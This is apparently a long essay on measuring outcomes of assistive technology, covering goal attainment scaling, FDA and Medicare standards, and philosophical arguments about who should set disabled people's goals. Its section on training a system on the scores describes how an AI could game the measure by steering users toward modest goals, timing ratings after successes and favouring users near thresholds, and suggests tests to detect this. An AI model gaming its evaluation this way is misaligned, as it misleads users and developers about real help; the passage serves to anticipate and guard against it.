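The Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, which occupational therapists developed around 1990, does not require a forecast. A therapist interviews the person about everyday activities that are going badly. The person chooses up to five and rates, from 1 to 10, how well they do each one and how satisfied they are with that. They rate the same activities again after treatment, and the result is the average change. Nobody can improve this result by setting a low target, but someone's satisfaction may rise because they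 have lowered their hopes. *Effectiveness of Family–Professional Collaboration on Functional Goals Achievement of Children*, a trial with children who have cerebral palsy, preferred GAS because it allows more flexible goals. Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, suggest using the two together, with the Canadian interview helping people work out their goals.

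The Individually Prioritised Problem Assessment, designed for assistive technology, works in a similar way. Before getting a device, people name up to seven problems they hope it will reduce and rate each from 1 to 5 for importance and for difficulty. They rate the difficulty again after using the device for a while.

### What reviews have found

Gaasterland and colleagues looked for evidence that GAS measures what it is supposed to. They found 58 relevant articles, 38 of them on drug studies, and concluded that the evidence was too poor to settle the question. Of the 18 articles that compared GAS with other measures, 14 reported significant correlations, but none had stated in advance what correlations to expect. In a later paper, *Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure in rare disease trials* (2019), Gaasterland, Jansen van der Weide and colleagues still considered the method inadequately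 validated for randomised trials and proposed a way to validate it.

One of the larger studies in the 2016 review followed 456 people who received botulinum toxin for stiff arm muscles after a stroke. Their goal scores correlated more strongly with their own opinion of how much they had benefited (0.45) than with the investigators' opinion (0.38) or the reduction in stiffness (0.28). This is roughly the right order if the purpose of the treatment is to help people do what they want with their arms.

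GAS seems to be good at detecting change. *Improving Self-Management Skills Among People With Spinal Cord Injury*, a trial protocol that uses GAS as the main outcome, cites evidence that it is more sensitive than two standard scales of independence in daily activities. This sensitivity comes partly from its design, because people choose goals on which they hope to improve, whereas a standard scale includes many activities that the treatment was never going to affect.

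Evidence on reliability is mixed. The same protocol cites a study in which students' scores on five goals, taken three days apart, correlated at between 0.75 and 1. *An Intervention for Sensory Difficulties in Children with Autism* cites research in which raters agreed closely on how measurable the goals were (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and how evenly spaced the levels were (0.96), but less on how difficult the goals were (0.77). Difficulty matters most of the three for comparing people, because the meaning of a score of 0 depends on it.

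Researchers often apply the method carelessly. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues cite a review of rehabilitation trials with children, in which the use of GAS scored an average of 4.7 out of 17 for quality. Only 20% of the studies reported any training in the method, and fewer than 10% reported how reliable their scales were. Trials that were otherwise well designed did no better.

Some trials also can't use the scores to compare treatments. *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers* found 11 randomised trials that used individual goals, six of them with GAS. Three of the six used GAS only in the treated group or as part of the treatment. Discussing goals and planning how to reach them may help people by itself, so a fair trial of a device needs a comparison group that also sets goals.

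Few trials of assistive technology have used GAS. Desmond, Layton and colleagues (2018), in *Assistive technology and people*, argue that users' own goals should define success, but observe that the field has tended to measure physical functioning and how often people use a device. One exception is *Experiences of Persons With Executive Dysfunction in Disability Care*, a study of Tessa, a social robot that gives spoken messages to people who have trouble planning and carrying out daily tasks. Each participant chose one goal with a carer, such as drinking four glasses of water a day.

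On the original scale, 0 means that the person did as well as expected. The Tessa study changed the scale so that 0 meant no change from the start and −1 meant a decline. A reader who applied the Tessa definitions to scores on the original scale would think that a person who scored 0 had made no progress, when they had done as well as expected.

### Objections and replies

Anyone who wants a high score can set low goals. If the woman's therapist had placed every 0 one level lower, the same drinks, dinners and chess games would have earned her +2, +2 and +1, and her score would have been 73 instead of 59. Kiresuk and Sherman proposed writing the goals down where others could inspect them, and assigning patients to treatments at random only after setting the goals. Easy goals then raise the scores of both groups, and the comparison stays fair unless so many people reach +2 that the scale can't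 separate the groups. This protection requires a comparison group, so a company that reported an average score of 65 among its own customers would have shown very little.

A more basic complaint is that the goals may not be the person's own. In the original method, a professional or a committee chose them. One sample scale, for a patient with a "fear of sex involvement", included marriage in the best outcome, which was a social norm as much as a treatment goal. Kiresuk and Sherman expected that written goals would at least expose a clinic that imposed middle-class values, since anyone could compare the goals with what patients had asked for. Later users of the method gave patients more say. In *Goal-Attainment Scaling as a Method for Evaluating Mental Health Programs*, an early paper, therapist and patient wrote the scale together. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues say that therapists treating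 long-term disability should work towards the person's goals even if they would have chosen others.

They also describe a compromise for when the patient and therapist disagree about what is realistic, which is to set the patient's hope as +2 and the therapist's expectation as 0. The two can then work on the same goal without first agreeing on how much progress to expect. This doesn't help when they want different things, and a shared goal can still be mainly the professional's or the carer's. For example, a goal of drinking four glasses of water a day might matter more to a carer worried about dehydration than to the person drinking them.

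Who does the scoring also matters. *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure* found that therapists' ratings of their clients' progress in a hospital mental health programme were a poor guide to other outcomes. Clients' own ratings were much better, but they did not correlate significantly with how well the clients adjusted to life in the community.

Research trials also restrict which goals people can choose. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues explain that a trial's goals have to be ones the treatment could plausibly affect. In a trial of a robot arm, the woman could choose the chess goal but not "see my sister more often", even if she wants that most. A high score would therefore show that the arm helped with goals it could affect, but she might still have preferred to spend the money on train fares to visit her sister.

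People's goals can also change during a trial. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues give the example of a patient who set a goal of walking to the bakery but now bakes bread at home. The original scale would record a failure. A clinician can write a new goal, but a researcher who allows this has to stop people from replacing every goal they are about to miss.

Because each score is relative to a forecast, the scores can't be used to rank people by how much they can do or how much they gained. Kiresuk and Sherman intended them for comparing randomised groups, where it isn't a problem if one person wants to play chess and another wants to cook. They advised caution in comparing different programmes, or the same programme over time.

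The arithmetic is harder to defend. The levels are ranks, but the formula adds them as if the steps between them were equal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its draft guidance *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023) that on a five-level scale, going from 1 to 3 may not be the same amount of change as going from 3 to 5. For the woman with the robot arm, the step from no dinners to one might mean far more than the step from five to six. Adding the levels also lets results cancel out. Someone who reaches +2 on one goal and −2 on another scores 50, the same as someone who does as well as expected on both.

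Researchers can analyse the levels with methods for ranked data and report how many people reached each level on each kind of goal. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues advise making the steps as equal as possible but acknowledge that nobody can test whether they are. The single score is convenient for a trial, but the three separate results are more useful to the woman and her therapist.

### What regulators and payers accept

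The FDA decides whether companies may sell medical products, including devices, in the United States. Its final guidance on choosing outcome measures, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), defines a clinical benefit as a positive effect on how a person "feels, functions, or survives". Under the guidance, a product should affect some aspect of health that matters to patients in daily life, and the company should have evidence that its measure reflects that aspect. A reduction in the energy wearers use to walk would therefore need some link to what they can do or feel. The guidance is not binding, and companies can propose other approaches.

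The FDA also discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient. A parent may report what they observe, such as how often a child starts a conversation, but should not report how anxious the child feels. An assistant who only records a disabled person's answers on the form is not a proxy.

The 2023 draft, which the FDA still described as a draft in October 2025, discusses GAS as a "personalized endpoint". One advantage is that people who never had a particular problem don't dilute the results. The FDA's concerns include goals the product can't affect, priorities that change and new problems nobody listed at the start. The agency therefore recommends also giving everyone the same set of assessments. A trial of robot arms could score each person's goals while checking all participants for pain and pressure sores.

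The FDA's 2018 guidance on migraine drugs already describes combining a common standard with an individual one. A drug has to free people from headache pain within two hours and improve the other migraine symptom each patient finds most bothersome.

Payers can apply a different standard. Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, covers equipment for use at home if it mainly serves a medical purpose and is generally not useful to someone without an illness or injury. Under a rule adopted in 2005, it pays for a wheelchair if a person's limited mobility significantly impairs activities such as using the toilet, eating, dressing, grooming and bathing in the usual places at home. A goal outside the home, such as getting to a chess club, doesn't count, however much it matters to the person.

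This rule tests whether a person needs the equipment, but doesn't require anyone to check afterwards whether they achieved what they wanted. It is easier to administer than individual goals, and it treats people with similar impairments alike. But it leaves out much of what people want technology for. The condition about usefulness to other people also counts against phones and tablets, on which much assistive AI runs. *Assistive Technology (AT), for What?* (Austin and Holloway, 2022) quotes an interviewee who describes insurers and social protection systems refusing to cover digital products such as mobile phones.

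### Training a system on the scores

GAS was designed to evaluate treatments after the fact. A developer could also use it as an objective function, training a robot arm or a coaching app to do whatever raises its users' scores. This would aim the system at goals its users had chosen, but it would also reward the system for exploiting any weakness in the method.

The score on each goal depends on how the result compares with what people expected, so a system can raise it by lowering expectations. An app that helped users write their goals could learn to recommend modest ones, and its advice to be realistic would sound sensible. A system that asked users to rate their own progress could learn to ask just after a success.

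The levels would distort its behaviour. On the woman's dinner scale, a fifth dinner adds nothing to her score, but a sixth raises it by a full level. A system serving many people would score highest by concentrating on those just below the next level and neglecting those far from it. It would also gain from offering her a fourth drink when she wasn't thirsty, and it would gain nothing by helping with anything she hadn't listed.

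GAS would also provide very little data. The program that tuned ankle exoskeletons learned from 50 choices per person, whereas GAS might produce three numbers in three months. Developers would have to combine scores from many users, but those scores are not comparable.

Kiresuk and Sherman foresaw a similar problem with therapists. They thought it best for therapists not to know which goals the committee had chosen, in case they worked only on those and neglected the patient's general improvement. This advice doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a robot arm can't help much with chess if nothing in its software represents the game. But developers could give the system the goals without the scoring levels. It would then be set up to help the woman feed herself, with no signal that the sixth dinner was worth more than the fifth. The FDA's draft similarly recommends that staff who assess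 patients not know the threshold for a meaningful improvement.

Kiresuk and Sherman also suggested having two committees independently set goals for the same patient, to see whether success on one set correlated with success on the other. A developer could run a similar test by asking each user for six goals and giving the system only three. If the user made progress on those three and none on the others, the system would probably have learned to raise the score without helping much with the rest of the user's life.

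## Who should decide: the arguments tested against the cases

Researchers can use goal attainment scaling whoever chose the goals, so the scores can't show who should choose them. Philosophers, lawyers and disability activists have argued for each of the four candidates: experts on normal function, the individual user, disabled people as a group, and a general account of well-being. Each argument works well for some assistive systems and badly for others.

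### Normal function and fair opportunity

No single idea has had more influence on philosophical discussions of health than normal function, according to Barnes, in *Disability, Health, and Normal Function*. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, who wanted to define health without any value judgement. His definition in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) has four parts:

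1. The standard of comparison is a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a body part or process is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class.
3. A healthy person's parts are all ready to perform their normal functions, when the occasion arises, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

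This explains some otherwise puzzling medical classifications. Human bodies normally make insulin but not vitamin C, so only the inability to make insulin is a disease. Colour blindness is classed as a disease, but the inability to smell carbon monoxide is not, because everyone has it, even though it probably kills more people.

Boorse did not think that calling something a disease settles whether to treat it. Doctors prescribe contraceptives to healthy people, and short sight would be an advantage to a man who wanted to avoid the infantry. His account also classifies people by their internal state, so a diabetic who takes insulin every day still has a disease. By the same reasoning, a tetraplegic man who can feed himself with a robot arm is exactly as unhealthy as he was without it. Boorse left mental health out of his argument because ideas about it were so controversial, so the argument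 provides no norm for eye contact or tactful emails.

Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, added the moral argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care*, he rejects the simple view that society must distribute health care by need because meeting health needs is what health care is for. Food processors exist to meet food-processing needs, he points out, and nobody objects to selling them to whoever will pay. Some further reason has to show why health needs matter to justice. His reason is opportunity:

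1. Health is normal functioning for the appropriate reference class.
2. Normal functioning makes a significant though limited contribution to the range of opportunities that people can reasonably exercise, and impairments shrink that range.
3. Justice requires society to protect fair equality of opportunity, a principle Daniels takes from John Rawls.
4. Society should therefore give everyone access to care that maintains or restores normal functioning.

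In his book *Just Health* (2008), Daniels counts "functional equivalents" of normal functioning among health needs, which brings in wheelchairs and robot arms.

Public funders can also use the argument to limit what they cover. Daniels complains that proposals for a "decent minimum" of care often list services or copy an average insurance package without explaining why those services belong. A funder that accepts his argument can explain why it pays for a hearing aid for a deaf person but not for a device that lets a hearing person listen through walls.

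The limit can look arbitrary to people it excludes. Daniels discusses the example of two boys who will both grow up to be very short, one because a brain tumour has left him without enough growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Only the first has a disease, although both will face the same disadvantages. Boorse himself remarks that shortness can reduce a person's quality of life more than a minor allergy does. Daniels accepts that such cases are hard but thinks a rough line most people can agree on is better than none. He came to believe that the principle could not set detailed priorities, and that funders also needed a fair public process to set them.

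Hearing aids are an even harder case because Boorse compares people with others of their own age. If most men of 80 have trouble following conversation in a noisy room, an 80-year-old with the same trouble is functioning normally. Boorse amended his definition to count limitations caused by the environment as diseases, so hearing loss from factory noise would qualify but typical loss from ageing would not. He acknowledged that some medical authorities disagree with him about ageing. An audiologist would have no reason to treat the two kinds of loss so differently.

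A funder could avoid the problem by comparing the man of 80 with younger adults, but would need a reason to prefer that comparison. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma argues in *What is it to be healthy?* (Kingma, 2007) that Boorse can't defend his claim that empirical facts alone determine health, because his choice of reference classes depends on a judgement about what matters. People differ biologically in many ways, and someone has to decide which differences should define a separate standard of health.

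### Doing the same thing in a different way

In *Against Normal Function* (2000), the philosopher of biology Ron Amundson distinguished the level of a function, or how well someone does something, from its mode, or how they do it. A wheelchair user may cover a kilometre of road faster than most people can walk it, so her level of mobility there is high even though her mode is unusual. Amundson argued that there is no biological reason to expect everyone who functions well to function alike, and that much of the disadvantage of an unusual mode comes from other people's unwillingness to accommodate it.

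Anita Silvers made a related argument in *A Fatal Attraction to Normalizing* (1998). One of her examples was children born with missing or shortened limbs because their mothers had taken the drug thalidomide during pregnancy. Professionals confused being able to do things with doing them in the usual way, so they fitted many of these children with artificial limbs that made them look more normal, even though the children could often do more with their own feet or short arms.

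This objection barely weakens Daniels's position, since a functional equivalent is by definition a different way of achieving the same end. It applies much better to systems designed to restore the usual way of doing something, such as the planned algorithm for stroke patients' arms, which would treat an effective but odd-looking way of lifting a cup as an error.

Applying the distinction to communication is harder because people disagree about what the end is. Looking at the speaker's face is one way to follow a conversation, but an autistic boy may follow it while looking at the floor. He has succeeded if the end is to follow the conversation and failed if it is to make eye contact. Similarly, fluency can be a way of getting a message across or an end in itself. Amundson and Silvers show that designers should justify any demand for the usual way of achieving an end, but somebody still has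 to say what the end is.

Standing and walking can also have practical advantages. People who push their own wheelchairs for decades often injure their shoulders, and a tall shelf is easier to reach from a standing position. A user who asks for an exoskeleton for these reasons values standing and walking as means to other ends.

### The user's authority and the user's knowledge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for leaving people to run their own lives: they have authority over what concerns only themselves, and even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The second reason is especially strong for assistive technology, since few designers have lived with their users' impairments, and no speech therapist could have predicted that someone would want to call her weekend "a bit of a circus".

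Image descriptions are the hardest case for this view because the user may be unable to check their accuracy. A blind man has every right to decide what he wants to know about a tube of ointment, but he may not be able to tell whether the software has read the dose correctly. Needing someone or something else to check the result doesn't reduce his authority over the goal, but a developer who treated his satisfaction as proof of accuracy would be letting him down.

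The machine may also influence the wishes it is supposed to follow. Andriella and colleagues report research in which people in health care settings trusted physical robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions. A review of 65 studies also found that people saw a physical robot more favourably than an on-screen version, and sometimes performed better with it. Users might therefore accept an offer to take over more often from a robot arm than from a message on a screen. Developers could test this by making the offer both ways and checking whether users keep the help once they are used to it.

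### The disability paradox

Outsiders are often poor judges of disabled people's lives. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Most outside observers would expect such lives to be undesirable.

Outsiders may rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do because they think about losing the use of their legs and forget that most of a paraplegic person's day consists of work, meals, television and other people. Another possible explanation is that disabled people have lowered their standards, so that "good" means less to them than to others. Jason Riis and colleagues reduced the effect of this possibility in a 2005 study by asking about mood at particular moments instead of life as a whole. For a week, 49 kidney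 patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people were prompted several times a day to record their moods on handheld computers. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse.

Other evidence suggests that disability does lower well-being on average. In 2007 Richard Lucas analysed long-running national surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell and on average did not recover. The 54.3% figure also does not show that disability makes no difference, since nearly half of that group gave a less positive answer.

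Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability makes people different without by itself making them worse off. Disability can involve real losses, but so can many other ways of being different. Her defenders attribute much of disabled people's lower average life satisfaction to poverty, exclusion and bad services, while critics reply that pain and fatigue would remain in a fairer society. Surveys can't easily separate these causes. *Disability and the Goods of Life* finds that sensory, mobility, intellectual and social disabilities are highly compatible with happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement. This means that a disabled person can have a good life, but not that any particular disabled person will find it as easy as a nondisabled person would.

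The dispute has practical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* connects the assumption that disabled people are badly off with denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants and with giving disabled lives a lower value. Health economists do the latter when they give a year of life with some condition a weight between 0 (as bad as death) and 1 (full health). If the general public gave a year with paraplegia a weight of 0.6 and paraplegic people gave it 0.85, the value assigned to that year would depend on whose weight was used.

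| What the funder could pay for | Value using the public's weight | Value using paraplegic people's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of full function for a paraplegic person | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Ten more years of life for a paraplegic person | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A funder who measures value in years of full health, and who believes paraplegic people when they say they are content, will put more value on saving their lives and less on restoring their function. Saying they are content therefore works against them when the funder considers an exoskeleton, because it makes the device look like poor value.

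This is a reason not to judge assistive technology by overall life satisfaction. A man can be happy with his life and still want to feed himself, just as a happy nondisabled person can want a better job. The paradox is also a reason to ask disabled people what they want from a device and to doubt designers' guesses about which losses matter most, but it doesn't show that people's own choices of device will turn out well.

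### Setting the terms of dependence

Users can decide for themselves and still get help from others. Jang and colleagues designed their idea of relational sovereignty to separate having authority from managing alone. They classify situations by whether a person acts without direct human help or relies on others, and by whether other people recognise the person's authority over the terms. The table gives examples from the research they reviewed.

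| | Others set the terms | The person sets the terms and others uphold them |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without direct help | Someone who doesn't speak in virtual reality ends up isolated because the platform favours voice chat | Someone with a chronic illness rests when necessary without losing support later |
| Relying on others | A family waits months while an insurer decides whether there is enough evidence for a child's device | A speaker who stutters displays "I'm not done" and the rest of the meeting waits |

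Jang and colleagues want designers to move people from the left column to the right, rather than from the bottom row to the top, as designers have usually tried to do. They define dependence as having someone else dictate the terms, with no ability to negotiate or refuse them. This can happen with a machine or a building as well as a carer. A man who asks his carer to feed him breakfast because he wants to work needs help but is not dependent in this sense. He would be dependent if an insurer cut the carer's hours and sent a robot.

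They also want users to decide what counts as success and to be able to revise it. One study they cite tested a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous. The system reduced parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with them. Some families still found the watch useful as a "bad cop" that could take the blame for unpopular rules. Measuring how much the children did alone would have missed both findings.

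Relational sovereignty is harder to apply when carers and colleagues have needs of their own. People who stutter helped design meeting software that makes fluent speakers wait before speaking again. A colleague with attention difficulties might lose her thought while she waits, and relational sovereignty provides no rule for choosing between her needs and those of the speaker who stutters. Jang et al. leave its use with groups for future research.

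The idea is also more useful for identifying a problem than for deciding what to do about it. An autistic clerk who softens her emails to keep her job is working on terms her manager has set. The obvious remedy is for the manager to change, but until he does, she still has to decide how to write to him.

### What one person's choice does to others

Her decision also affects other autistic employees. Suppose there are ten in the company, and each has a 15% chance of losing the job this year if nobody masks. Every employee who masks makes the manager more used to soft emails, which adds two percentage points to the risk for each employee who doesn't mask. Masking reduces an employee's own risk to 10% but causes 12 points of harm over the year. As in the earlier example, losing the job counts as 100 points of harm.

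| How many of the other nine mask | Expected harm from writing in one's own way | Expected harm from masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 |
| 9 | 33 | 22 |

If nobody masks, nobody has a reason to start. But once four do, everyone else is better off joining them, and all ten end up with an expected harm of 22 points instead of 15. Anyone who then stopped alone would face 33 points, so a chatbot that gave each of them perfect individual advice would leave them all masking. At least seven would have to stop together to be better off, which is a reason for them to act through a union or a disability organisation.

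In a 1998 essay on cosmetic surgery, the philosopher Margaret Olivia Little argued that a surgeon who helps patients meet an unjust standard of appearance can become complicit in it, particularly by promoting it and profiting from it. The surgeon may sometimes help a patient who is suffering, but should also oppose the standard. By her reasoning, a company could offer email softening on request, but it would be wrong to describe autistic people's own style as unprofessional in its advertising.

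Decisions about data and default settings also affect disabled people as a group. Someone who stutters can consent to a recording of her own voice, but the rules for transcribing it will affect how software treats people who never gave consent. Jang and colleagues relate this problem to two frameworks from Indigenous data governance. Under the OCAP principles, from First Nations in Canada, communities should own, control, access and possess data about their people. The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. StammerTalk exercised similar control over its recordings. Jang and colleagues caution that borrowing these ideas is no substitute for the political aims of the Indigenous movements that developed them.

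A group can also be wrong about its members or overrule them. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, for children. Many deaf people saw the implants as a threat to sign language and Deaf culture. In 2000 the association accepted them as one option among several. Children who get an implant early usually learn to understand speech better, so parents who followed the 1991 statement could not simply reverse their decision in 2000. Parents who chose an implant and neglected sign language may also have done harm that was hard to undo, especially if the implant worked badly.

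Stuttering shows how a group's authority can be limited to what its members share. Contributors to a dataset can reasonably control who uses it, but they have no good reason to stop a fellow contributor from using a fluency program for a phone call. Using the program adds slightly to the pressure on others to speak fluently, but so does practising with a speech therapist, and few people would let a group forbid that.

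### Well-being for everyone

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu think the comparison with normal functioning is fundamentally mistaken. In their welfarist account (2009), a disability is a stable physical or psychological trait that makes a person's life worse in their circumstances by making it hard to exercise some ability. They exclude harm from other people's prejudice. A trait can therefore be a disability in one environment but not in another, and even a typical trait can be a disability.

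Savulescu and other welfarists similarly define enhancement as any biological or psychological change that makes a person more likely to have a good life in their circumstances. IEET, an institute for technology ethics, published a discussion objecting that this definition also covers good nutrition, sports training and academic study. Welfarists intend this breadth because they see no important moral line between treating a disease and improving a healthy person. On their view, the two short boys would have an equal claim to growth hormone if it would help them equally. But a public funder would lose the limit that Daniels offers and would have to compare hearing aids with violin lessons.

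Welfarists also need an account of what makes a life good, and the three standard kinds of theory can disagree even about a small case. Suppose an AAC user accepts the suggested reply "It was good, thanks" because typing her own answer would take three minutes. Hedonists, who count only pleasure and pain, would approve if the quick reply keeps the conversation pleasant. Those who think well-being is getting what one wants would ask whether she wanted to use her own words more than to save time. Those who think certain things are good for everyone might count friendship in favor of the suggestion and self-expression against it.

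Amartya Sen's capability approach measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), he imagined a disabled man who was cheerful despite his difficulties. A society that distributed resources by happiness would give him nothing extra, even though he might need more money than other people just to get around. Sen thought the man had a claim to be able to move about, however cheerful he was. Under this approach, being content would no longer count against a person in the funder's calculation above.

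Capabilities are real options, so a person can have one without using it. A man who could eat with his robot but asks a friend to feed him still has the capability to feed himself. An evaluator who counted only the meals he ate with the robot would underestimate its benefit to him. But he lacks the capability if the robot takes half an hour to set up and nobody has time to help, even if the robot is in the room.

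Sen left the choice of which capabilities matter to public discussion. Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), defended using her own list for everyone, including people with severe intellectual disabilities. She based the list partly on an idea of what characterizes the human species, and wrote that a decent society would prevent the most severe impairments if it could. Her norm is openly ethical, unlike Boorse's statistical one, but someone who is happy with a life that doesn't match the list may find it no easier to accept.

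Whichever account is best, someone has to apply it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers build AI systems to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. It mentions health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, and notes that what counts as flourishing varies between cultures and individuals. It also warns that such systems could contain hidden assumptions about the good life and push users towards a narrow set of values. To address this, it proposes letting users and communities decide what the system should aim for. A user could, for example, authorise it to hold her to a long-term goal when she is tempted to give up.

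This is a sensible safeguard, but it returns most of the decision to the user or the group and leaves open which should prevail when they disagree. The account of flourishing is then mainly a source of questions. An app for autistic adults could ask whether a user has considered how tiring a goal might be, and drop the subject if he says he has.

### People who cannot easily state a goal

Some people with advanced dementia, severe brain injuries or profound intellectual disabilities can't describe what they want from a device. Courts and families have traditionally made decisions for them according to their best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity.

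In supported decision-making, the person still decides. A supporter might explain the options in simpler language, let the person try two devices, or interpret a gesture that strangers would miss. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that states must replace substitute decision-making with this kind of support. If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, others should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of the person's best interests.

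Suppose either a robot or a carer could feed a woman who doesn't use words. The robot gets slightly more food into her, but she turns away from it, whereas she smiles and leans forward when the carer picks up the spoon. A judgement about her best interests might favour the robot if nutrition is the main concern, but the best interpretation of her preferences clearly favours the carer.

The evidence can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will (their deeply held commitments) from their preferences at a given moment. A man with dementia may have insisted all his life on feeding himself and now seem happiest when someone feeds him. The convention's text protects both his will and his preferences but doesn't rank them.

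Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the committee's position would harm some of the people it was meant to protect. A person with severe psychosis or delirium may refuse treatment that he would want if he were well, and a complete ban on deciding for him could endanger his health or his life. Nina Kohn and colleagues had warned in 2013 that there was little evidence about how supported decision-making works in practice, and that supporters might impose their own wishes while appearing only to help.

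Facilitated communication is a notorious example of this in AAC. A helper holds the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while the person types. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested it with 12 people by sometimes showing the typist and the helper different pictures. None of the 12 typed the right name for a picture that the helper had not seen, and sometimes they typed the name of the helper's picture. The helpers did not know that they were writing the messages.

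A language model that turns a few unclear selections into fluent sentences could create the same illusion. Developers could test for it in a similar way, by showing the user things the model has no information about, asking what they were, and checking whether the answers are right more often than chance. The test is fair only if the device's vocabulary includes the answers and the user understands the questions.

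Supporters can still learn a lot from a user's behaviour. They can offer the same choice on several days, change the order of the options, and ask two people who know the user to interpret the response separately. If the two agree and the user keeps making the same choice, that is fairly good evidence of a preference. Someone else may have to decide when the evidence is poor and the danger is serious, for example if the user keeps choking on food from a feeding robot.

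### Comparing the cases

The arguments fit some assistive systems better than others, depending on whether users can judge the result, whether harm may appear late, whether the system burdens other people, and whether a choice is easy to undo or shared with others. The table compares the eight systems on these four points.

| System | Can users judge the result? | Delayed harm | Costs to others | Reversible or shared? |
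|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton settings | Comfort, but often not energy use or joint load | Possible damage to joints and skin | Few | Reversible, apart from injuries |
| Hearing aid settings | Mostly | Hearing damage if too loud | Few | Reversible, apart from hearing damage |
| Help from a robot arm | Yes, after some practice | Little sign of any | Carers may lose space or gain time | Reversible |
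| Suggested sentences | Yes, but correcting them may take too long | Possible drift towards the model's wording | Listeners may need the speaker's own answer | Users can change settings but not take back what they said |
| Image descriptions | Usefulness, but often not accuracy | Possible if users act on an error | People in the picture may lose privacy | Training data and default rules are shared |
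| Emotion-reading glasses | Children can report only part of it | Possible exhaustion and low self-acceptance | Relatives give time but may benefit | The child can take them off, but habits may last |
| Softened emails | Wording, but not all the later effects | Possible loss of confidence in one's own voice | More pressure on others to mask | Each email is separate, but expectations are shared |
| Transcripts of stuttered speech | Mostly, if they can see the transcript | Little sign of any | Wrong defaults affect others who stutter | Display can be individual, but data are shared |

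The individual user has the best claim to decide when the result is easy to judge, harm would show up quickly and the choice is easy to reverse. Good examples are how much a robot arm helps and how loud a hearing aid is, below a safe limit. A mistake with either causes the user brief inconvenience, and nobody else is better placed to notice it. Professionals can still provide initial settings, as long as users can easily change them and have time to practise.

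Users need experts when they can't judge the result or when the harm comes late, but mainly to check facts and set safety limits. An engineer who knows how much load damages cartilage can cap the torque of an exoskeleton without deciding whether its wearer should want to walk. A sighted person can check a medicine label without deciding what a blind person should ask about. Normal function is useful evidence of what a joint or an ear can tolerate, but it is much less useful for communication, where possible harms include exhaustion and loss of confidence. People who have lived with the results, such as autistic adults who had social coaching as children, are probably the best experts on those harms.

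Burdens on carers and bystanders are a reason to use a general account of well-being, which applies to disabled and nondisabled people alike. If a robot arm blocks the kitchen for an hour, judging it by the user's goals or a disability organisation's policy gives too little weight to the carer's lost hour. With a capability account, we can compare what the user and the carer are each able to do with and without the robot. The comparison includes both people, though equal weights may be wrong, since eating matters more than convenient access to a counter.

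Disabled people collectively have the strongest claim to decide on data, default settings and the norms that individual choices put under pressure. No single person who stutters can choose the transcription rules for a training set, and if the group did not choose them, a company would choose them for everyone. Where the software can offer an individual setting, the group's authority can be limited to the default, since members who disagree can quickly change it for themselves.

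The glasses for autistic children do badly in almost every column, and the adults who chose the goal also stood to benefit from it. Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's "right to an open future" (1980) gives parents some guidance, which is to protect options the child may want as an adult. It supports teaching a child to recognise anger, if the lessons work, because the child can later choose not to use the skill, but it gives much less support to training a child to look at faces by habit. The child's objections should count throughout, and autistic adults could say which skills they were glad to have learned.

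Public funding is a separate issue because taxpayers pay for every device. Daniels's limit is most useful here. A funder can use loss of function to decide who is eligible and then let each person choose what the help is for, including an end that most people would achieve in some other way. A woman with tetraplegia would qualify for a robot arm because she can't use her hands, and she could spend her afternoons using it to play chess.
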